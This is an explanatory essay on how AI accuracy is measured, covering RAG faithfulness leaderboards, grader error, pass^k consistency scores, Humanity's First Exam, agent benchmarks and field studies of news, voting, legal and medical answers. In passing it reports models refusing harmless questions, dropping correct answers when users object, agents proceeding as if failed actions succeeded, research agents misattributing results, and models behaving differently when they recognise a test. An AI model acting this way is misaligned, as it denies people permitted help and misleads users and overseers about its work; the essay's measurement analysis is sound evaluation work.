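Businesses often give a model their own documents and ask it to answer from them, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A tester can check these answers by comparing them with the documents, without knowing whether the documents are true.

Vectara, a company that sells software of this kind, runs a well-known ranking of models by how faithfully they summarise documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper about the ranking, explains that Vectara has published hallucination rates since 2023, using a detection model that looks for statements the document doesn't support. Because such detectors make mistakes, the company developed FaithJudge, a language model that grades with the help of hallucinations people have marked. Vectara has also replaced the original documents with a larger,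 harder set.

This kind of scoring does not penalise a model for repeating a document's error, but may penalise it for correcting the error from its own knowledge. A summary that copies whole sentences is also very unlikely to be marked down. The test therefore measures faithfulness to the document, which a company needs when it asks for a summary of a contract, but it gives little evidence of whether the model's statements about the world are true.

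In more demanding tests, the model has to find the right document first. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models on 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in its folder, and three times with irrelevant ones added. The last column shows wrong answers that a model gave without the harness cutting off its search and forcing it to answer.

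| Model | Correct, relevant documents only | Correct, full folder | Wrong and unforced, full folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 9.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 32.5% |

All six models did worse with the full folder. They still got at least 92% right on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% on the seven questions that needed five look-ups.

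Part of the gap between Fable's 5.7% and Gemini's 32.5% is another effect of the denominator. In 55% of its attempts, Fable kept searching until the harness forced an answer. The last column leaves out errors in those forced answers but still counts the attempts in the total. Of the answers Fable gave freely, 13% were wrong, which is still much lower than the 32.5% for Gemini, which was never forced to answer.

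With 41 questions, each accuracy score has a standard error of about six points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Sánchez, who works for a small company called Toryx, audited the grader and found that several conclusions depended on it and that two questions were defective. The errors also aren't all hallucinations, since a model may have failed to find the right file, misread it, or put its answer in a form that the grader rejected.

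Artificial Analysis combines correctness and faithfulness in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The benchmark has 120 private tasks. Three judges compare each document with its source material. A document gets no credit from a judge who finds a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a law firm would treat a brief with an invented fact, although the judges have to decide what is material.

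### When the grader is wrong

Researchers usually decide how far to trust an automated grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The students agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. HalluHard's grader agreed with the students' joint verdict 87.9% of the time, and SAFE agreed with it 81.8% of the time.

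To see what such errors do to a published rate, let h be the true rate of false claims, m the share of false claims that the grader misses, and f the share of good claims that it wrongly rejects. Then:

Measured rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

A tester who knows m and f can work backwards:

h = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

We can't calculate m and f separately from an agreement rate of 88%. If both were 12%, Opus's measured rate of 29.6% on HalluHard's research questions with search would mean a true rate of about 23%, and GPT-5.2's 52.6% would mean about 53%. The grader would have overstated Opus's error rate somewhat but ranked the two models correctly.

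The same grader would also obscure a real improvement in a model that makes few errors. If the developer halved the true error rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 13.5% to 12.8%. A test meant to measure error rates of a few per cent therefore needs a grader that very rarely rejects a true claim.

Short answers are easier to grade, but instructions to a grader can contain mistakes too. The prompt that Jackson and colleagues published requires a number to match the answer key to its last significant figure, but one of its examples counts a height of 1.75 metres as correct when the key says 1.73. It also treats "100.2 million" as correct when the key is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the key is 28. These mistakes probably affect few questions, and outsiders can see them only because the firm published the prompt.

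A change of grader can also be mistaken for a change in the models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its Intelligence Index in August, scores rose slightly, which the firm attributed to better grading. Regrading the older models' answers avoids this mistake.

Human checks are slow. Fan and colleagues' annotators needed about ten hours for their roughly 120 claims because they had to understand the research papers first. A tester with time for only a small sample should include both claims the grader accepted and claims it rejected, since checking only the rejected ones can't reveal false claims that it accepted.

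## Measuring whether a model is right every time

Benchmark scores and hallucination rates are averages, and an average can stay the same while many individual results change. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on benchmark tasks five times each. The average score hardly changed between runs, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. But of 24 tasks solved at least once, only 12 were solved all five times. A benchmark that ran each task once could have counted any of the 24 as solved.

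### Three scores from the same runs

To measure consistency, testers give the model the same question several times. If p is the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly on one try, they can calculate three scores by averaging over all the questions:

pass@1 = average of p

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵏ

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions a model gets right in a single try. Two other measures give the model k tries at each question: pass@k is the share it gets right at least once, and pass^k is the share it gets right every time. Programmers use pass@k because they can often run a program's tests and throw away the attempts that fail. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k for work in which the agent has to succeed every time.

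Nobody knows p, so testers estimate the scores from n runs of each question, of which c are correct:

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every choice of four contains a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Calculating pass^4 as (5/6)⁴ instead gives 48%, and on average this shortcut overstates how consistent models are.

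### Random failures and repeated ones

A model with a pass@1 of 97% can have a pass^4 anywhere from about 89% to 97%. If it has a 3% chance of failing each question, its pass^4, the chance of getting a question right four times in a row, is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If it always fails the same 3% of questions and no others, its pass^4 is still 97%. Most models fall between these limits. For example, a model that is always right on 94% of questions and right half the time on the other 6% also has a pass@1 of 97%, but its pass^4 is about 94%.

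The pattern of failures determines which remedies work. If the failures are random, a user can ask three times and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. If the model always fails the same questions, asking again doesn't help, and getting the same answer three times may make the user trust a mistake. A company can learn to send those questions to a person, though.

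Because pass^k is an average across tasks, it may stay the same when an update fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore uses paired statistical tests to compare repeated runs of each task under different conditions.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind and other parts of Google published a test of whether leading models consistently answer easy questions correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question, called the seed, and three variants that need the same skill. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants use other pictures and ask about the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant. Other questions involve sorting lists,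 following formatting instructions, or counting coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Images are included in 316 of the prompts.

Four people tried each seed without a calculator or other aids, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its seed. They then audited the remaining 251 families and removed 115, mostly because a question was ambiguous, a variant had changed the task or the answer key was wrong.

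The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without web search or other tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. The main score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 scores of the four prompts in a family, averaged over all families. It estimates how often a model would answer all four prompts correctly four times each. This standard is so strict that a model that answers three prompts correctly in all six runs and the fourth in five scores 33% for the family, although it got 23 of 24 answers right.

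The table gives the top five models and three others. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
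| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% ± 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% ± 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% ± 6.0 |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on families, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions, which the test counts as failures. Without the refusals, its family score would be 67.4%.

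GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were nearly all on the same prompts, about eleven of the 544. All three of its scores are within half a point of each other, whereas if its failures were random, its pass^4 would be about 91% and its pass@4 almost 100%. If those eleven prompts were all in different families, they alone would lower the family score to 92%. At low reasoning effort, Astra's pass@4 was also 97.9%, but its pass^4 was 90.7%. More reasoning made the model consistent on prompts it could already sometimes answer, but apparently did little for the rest.

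This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Kelly and colleagues argue that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because nearly all of them score 100% on family pass@4. But that score requires only one right answer in 16 tries across four questions. A model could fail three of the four questions every time and still score 100%. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and these failures look more like missing abilities than lapses.

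Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A language model that sorted the errors by cause attributed 73% to visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects. A second model, from a different company, attributed 72%. This is partly because 58% of the prompts have images, but the average image prompt still produced at least about twice as many wrong answers as the average text prompt. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

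People had the opposite pattern. Before the researchers removed the harder seeds, people did best on the visual questions (84%) and worst on the mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). Users therefore can't predict where a model will fail from what they themselves find easy.

### What the exam's scores can't show

The scores are not error rates for ordinary easy questions, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. They kept a seed only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar rule to the variants, using seven models. When they later cut each family from five prompts to four, they usually dropped a defective variant or the one that models found easiest. The paper doesn't report how many easy questions were left out because no model got them wrong. If that was 95% of all the questions tried, and today's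 models would also get all of those right, Astra's 2.2% error rate on the exam would correspond to about 0.1% on easy questions in general.

The choice of earlier models may also have affected the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and the two models added for the variants came from Google and Anthropic. If a company's new models share some of its earlier models' weaknesses, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. The size of this effect is unknown.

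Google also has an interest in the result. It wrote the questions, generated many of the images with Gemini and used Gemini as the grader. But OpenAI's models took three of the first four places, so any bias towards Google can't have been very strong. When Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong, it found that only 3% might have been correct. Even so, a few mistakes in the answer key could matter at the top of the ranking, where Astra consistently fails only about eleven prompts.

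With 136 families, the margins of error are too wide to rank neighbouring models with confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, but its 5.5-point lead over GPT-6.2 Sol could be chance. As with GPQA Diamond, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so more runs would barely reduce it. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of one task from variation between tasks.

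Outsiders can rerun only part of the exam, because Google published 112 prompts in 28 families and kept the other 432 private to prevent contamination. On the public part, one family is worth 3.6 points, so a rerun could expose a large error in a published score but not a small one. Google's developers are also closer to the private prompts than anyone else, which is a reason to be more cautious about the scores of future Gemini models.

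The exam doesn't show how people would do under the same rules. On the final seeds, people were right 90.8% of the time, below the leading models' accuracy on the whole exam. If a person had that accuracy on every question and made mistakes at random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. So a family score of 80% or 90% is not obviously worse than human performance, although people's mistakes would be different and mostly not about images.

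### Agents that carry out whole tasks

An inconsistent agent can issue the wrong refund or cancel a booking by mistake. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking and office support, running each task 20 times. In a typical task, a customer played by another language model asks to change part of an order. The agent has to find the order, check the company's policy, ask for any missing details and update the records. A program then checks the database and fails the attempt if any change is wrong, missing or unnecessary.

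Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only 0.03% of them in all 20 runs, so it must have been very dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model, was only nine points behind on pass@1, at 57.4%, but completed just 17.6% of the tasks in all 20 runs. For a business that wants to hand over certain tasks completely, the difference between the two models is much larger than pass@1 suggests.

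The choice of score matters even more for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, 51.7% in an average run and 10.9% in every run. A company could truthfully advertise any of these figures as the model's success rate.

Some of the inconsistency came from the simulated customer, which worded its replies differently from run to run and sometimes made up facts. Automated judges flagged about 6% of its messages for made-up facts, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. The harness may also have lowered some models' scores. Most agents ran at medium effort, and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% on single tries, lower than the older GPT-5.4's 65.4%.

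Agents' progress on consistency is less clear. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also made some agents fail.

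An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score on this consistency measure, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. One of the two benchmarks also had only 26 usable tasks, because the researchers excluded 24 in which an earlier review had found errors.

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models have improved quickly since then, at least on short questions. On Humanity's First Exam, the family score was 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out a few months later. The researchers used neither model to choose the questions, so the selection doesn't explain the gain. However, the exam has no multi-step tasks, and agents may have improved less on those.

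### How errors add up over many steps

An agent is less likely to get every step right on a longer task, just as a longer answer is more likely to contain a false claim. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and the agent can't repair its mistakes, it completes a task of n steps with probability sⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
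| 95% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Small improvements per step therefore have large effects on long tasks. With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to 138 steps. To complete a 200-step task nine times out of ten, the agent could make only about one error per 1,900 steps.

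The tasks that Li and colleagues used take about six actions on average. By this formula, Claude Opus 5's 66.5% would mean that each action succeeds about 93.5% of the time. But the number of actions explains only part of the results. Across the 14 models that the researchers had not trained themselves, the success rate was highest on retail tasks (59%), which averaged 4.4 actions, and lowest on insurance tasks (33%), which averaged only 4.7. Travel tasks took almost twice as many actions as insurance tasks but had a higher success rate (40%). Some steps are much harder than others, so a tester can't reliably predict an agent's results on long tasks from its average error rate on short ones.

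The formula also underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of these errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 200 steps rises from 13% to 82%. Many agents are still poor at correcting their mistakes. On average across the models, Li and colleagues classified about 80% of failed attempts as failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. In some of these attempts, the agent carried on as if the action had worked.

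## Checking accuracy in everyday use

Li and colleagues gave their agents a written policy and used a database to check whether they followed it. People who ask a chatbot about a rash, a refund or a voting deadline usually have neither, so a benchmark score can be a poor guide to the answers they get. The alternative is a field study, in which testers ask the products people use ordinary questions and experts judge the answers.

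### Why test scores may not carry over

Benchmark writers remove ambiguous questions, but users still ask them. When the consumer organisation Which? asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT answered that it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, the European countries without border checks between them. The requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. A benchmark question would have given the traveller's nationality, but users often leave out such details because they don't know which ones matter.

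Facts also change, but an answer key stays the same until someone updates it. A model can answer many history questions correctly and still give last year's registration deadline as the current one.

The product may also run a weaker model than the one in the announcement, or the same model with less reasoning. For example, OpenAI made the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users of ChatGPT a month before it announced GPT-6 Astra. Quality can also vary between kinds of AI product. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that NPR, the American public radio network, ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked AI products about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

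Finally, models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

### How to run a field study

1. Collect questions that users have really asked, or have people who know the subject write realistic ones. Keep the vague ones. Only a random sample of real questions gives an error rate for ordinary use.
2. Write down the correct answers and their sources before reading the model's answers.
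3. Ask through the public product with its default settings and no chat history. Record the date, the location, the name of the model and the links it gives.
4. Ask again on other days and in other words, and ask follow-up questions.
5. Remove the products' names and have experts grade the answers, with at least two experts grading some of the same ones.
6. Publish the questions, the answers, the rubric and the number of answers that received each grade.

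The fourth step matters because a model may give up a correct answer when the user objects. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) summarises a November study by UNESCO and University College London. Researchers asked 15 models factual questions about the climate and then disputed the correct answers. Every model eventually accepted at least one false claim, though the summary doesn't say how often this happened. A study that asks only one question per conversation can't detect this kind of error.

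Few studies follow all six steps, mainly because expert grading is slow and products change while it goes on.

### News and current affairs

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest field studies, which the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters based the questions on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and didn't choose them for difficulty. With the assistants' names hidden, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

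The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not always with accuracy. The most common problem was sourcing, with significant faults in 31% of answers, including missing links and links to pages that didn't support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20%.

The difference matters most for Gemini, which had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, about twice as many as any other assistant. Its sourcing was at fault in 72% of answers. The journalists found significant problems with factual accuracy in only 94 of Gemini's 675 answers (14%), the lowest share of the four assistants. ChatGPT had the highest, with 135 of 678 (20%). Gemini was therefore the worst choice for readers who wanted to check an answer, even though its answers may have been the most accurate.

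The study has some weaknesses. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few users do this, and it gave the assistants an extra chance to get the sourcing wrong. The broadcasters also want more control over how AI companies use their work, so they aren't neutral. Their coordinators rechecked every significant problem a journalist had reported, which guards against unfair marks but doesn't find errors the journalists missed.

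The share of the BBC's own answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one, which is some evidence of progress. OpenAI then changed ChatGPT's free default model from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 before the results came out. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, which describes products from the spring of 2025.

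*Introducing NewsBench*, from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gives newer figures from a different test. About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The share was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. In the 2025 study, journalists found at least a minor inaccuracy in about half of ChatGPT's answers. Some of the difference is probably real progress, but the questions, the graders and the definition of an error also changed.

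*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results from the British charity Full Fact's benchmark. For ten weeks, the charity asked leading models the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's fact-checkers graded the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

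The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. However, some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. In a few cases, a model's answers clearly changed from day to day.

As with repeated runs of GPQA Diamond, asking the same questions daily adds little evidence about questions outside the set. Ten weeks of 22 questions come to 1,540 answers per model. If ρ is the correlation between the marks for two answers to the same question, and the tester asks each question m times, then

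Effective number of questions = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 70 and a guessed ρ of 0.8, the 1,540 answers give about as much information as 27 independent questions would. Full Fact can therefore say a lot about how the answers to these 22 questions vary, but an overall error rate estimated from them would have a wide margin of error.

The choice of questions also explains why the results of Full Fact's earlier trial looked worse. That trial asked models about false claims and fake images circulating online, and Full Fact found that they sometimes got these wrong even after it had published a fact-check.

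### Questions about voting

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots with questions about how to vote. These questions suit a field study because election offices publish the correct answers and a mistake can cause someone to lose their vote.

States United's *AI and Elections* covers two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In autumn 2025, the organisation, which works on elections, found verifiable errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In early 2026, it found none in 402 answers.

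de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, report a larger test from June by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation. They consulted election officials and wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. They put these to six models in English and Spanish, with web search on, and compiled the correct answers from official sources before grading. They also asked five leading questions per state that contained false or disputed claims.

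A third study, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), tested seven chatbots in October. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's account of the study.

| Study | Date | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Autumn 2025 | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
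| States United | January–February 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| IFPG, from Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate, on how to vote | 13.9% |
| IFPG, from Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

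Differences in definitions and questions explain much of why the reported error rates fell to zero in the winter and rose again by the summer. States United counted only false statements, so an answer that left out half the candidates for governor still counted as accurate. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete in 88.9% of cases. Partway through the study, Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions, so at least 79 of the 402 answers were just lists of links, which contain hardly any statements that could be false. Without those 79, finding no errors in the remaining 323 answers would still allow a true error rate of about 0.9% if the answers were independent. They were repeated answers to a few questions, so they aren't independent, and the true rate could be higher.

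ISD made its test harder by choosing states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute. It also set a higher standard for a complete answer. De la Fuente and colleagues describe 12% of English answers as potentially misleading enough to affect someone's ability to vote. But in their rubric, they define an "incomplete" answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so 12% seems too low as a measure of possible harm.

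In Spanish, 55% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English, and every model did worse in Spanish. A company that tests only in English would miss this gap. On the leading questions in English, however, no model endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time.

News reports often quote the worst figure from a study. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found basic facts wrong at rates "as high as 48 percent". The average rate could be far lower than this maximum.

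Wrong answers don't always leave people worse informed, since people may check elsewhere or might otherwise have read something worse. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that about one in eight of the British voters studied had used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election. It found little evidence that using them made people less informed. This is reassuring about political knowledge in general, but a wrong answer about something specific, such as a deadline, can still harm the person who relies on it.

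### The tested model and the delivered product

ChatGPT did much better than Claude in all three 2026 tests that compared them. In ISD's test, GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In IFPG's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. In Forum AI's test, the figures were 9% and 41%, again in ChatGPT's favor. However, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's ranking for factual knowledge.

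These results are compatible because they involve different models and different tasks. Sonnet 4.6 was the free version of Claude, while Fable 5.2 is newer, and Artificial Analysis ran it at maximum effort without web search. Answering voting questions depends on finding the current official page, and a model with excellent memory can still search badly or rely on an old page. Someone choosing a free chatbot for such questions should give more weight to the field studies.

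Even ISD didn't test quite what voters use, because it accessed five of its six models through interfaces meant for developers, which may lack the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the public apps. Meta offered no comparable interface, so the analysts typed their questions into its chatbot by hand. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore warn against comparing Meta's results directly with the others.

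A tester can measure the effect of the route by asking the same questions through both the app and the interface. Only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong count as evidence. Suppose that out of 500 questions the app alone gets 40 wrong and the interface alone gets 20 wrong. If there were no real difference, each of those 60 errors would be equally likely to come from the app or the interface. Here z = (40 − 20)/√60, or about 2.6, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison takes far fewer questions than estimating two separate error rates. The tester should ask through both routes on the same day, since the product can change overnight.

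### Legal research tools

The best-known field test of a reliability claim examined AI tools for legal research. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers in the United States, began selling AI tools that answer questions using the publishers' own databases. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the tools with more than 200 questions, some with a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

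Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool in about 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated in 43%. The databases therefore helped, but they fell far short of eliminating hallucinations. Because the test included deliberately difficult questions, these aren't the rates a lawyer would see in ordinary work.

In response to the study, LexisNexis said its promise covered only the linked citations, which lead to real documents, and not the accuracy of every answer. That is a much narrower promise than most buyers would have understood. Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, a tool for practical guidance. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated more often than the practical guidance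 tool. The company also reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which were based on how customers used the product. Both sides could be right if customers ask easier questions than the researchers did, but outsiders couldn't check because the company didn't publish its tests.

Later tests suggest that the tools have improved. In October 2025, Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three smaller companies' legal research products against human lawyers. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The study didn't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so it doesn't update the Stanford figures. Vals AI had also let companies withdraw from its first legal study before publication, and LexisNexis did. Studies that publish results only with the vendor's consent will tend to leave out the worst products.

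### Medical advice

A trial at Oxford shows how much can go wrong when people interact with a model. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the condition might be and where to seek help. They assigned some to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and let the others use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the comparison group in about 47%. The models could identify the conditions, but people often gave them incomplete information and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion among several others. Simulated patients played by a language model got better results than real people. A company that tests its medical chatbot with simulated patients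 may therefore overestimate how well it works.

The trial first appeared in 2025, and the models it tested are now old. Newer models are better at asking for the information they need. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft reports on simulated cases in which its AI system had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. The system was right in 80% of the more typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for general physicians. On very hard cases, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. This answers the objection that models do well only when they are given all the facts. But real patients can forget symptoms or misunderstand a question, and the study didn't test whether members of the public would do better with such a system.

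OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians who had an AI tool checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run this study of its own technology, and the users were trained staff. The contrast with the Oxford study suggests that accuracy in use depends heavily on who is using the model and what the product requires them to do.

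### Paid work and research

For longer work, a tester can ask whether a client would accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) does this with 240 freelance projects that people had been paid to complete, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

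In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six of the 240 projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With a sample of that size, the standard error of Fable's score is about three points, so its lead and the progress over the year are both too large to be due to chance.

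The index still differs from ordinary freelance work. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and its judges can compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version, which a client wouldn't have. A client also has to find out which results are good. Suppose a person would charge $600 for a project, and a client tries the agent first and hires the person only if the agent's work isn't good enough. At a 41.3% success rate, this saves money on average if the agent and the checking together cost less than 0.413 × $600, or about $248, assuming the check catches every bad result.

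Checking can be difficult even when all the files are available. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. Nine agents had each worked on 15 open problems for a benchmark, and a language model acting as judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The low pass rate suggested that the agents might have invented their results.

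Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report one model's accuracy as another's. Simply searching the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

They also wrote a program that checks whether the words around a number match the place it came from. People agreed with 78 of the program's 85 approvals. But it approved only about a quarter of the claims it checked, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a number that a checker can't confirm may still be right. The original figure of 21 out of 135 is also uncertain, because on a sample of 30 papers, a second AI judge passed twice as many as the first.

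### What incident counts can show

Most people hear about AI errors through incidents. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such material held more than 500 cases by the end of 2025. Consultants have had similar trouble. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication from the accounting firm contained AI hallucinations.

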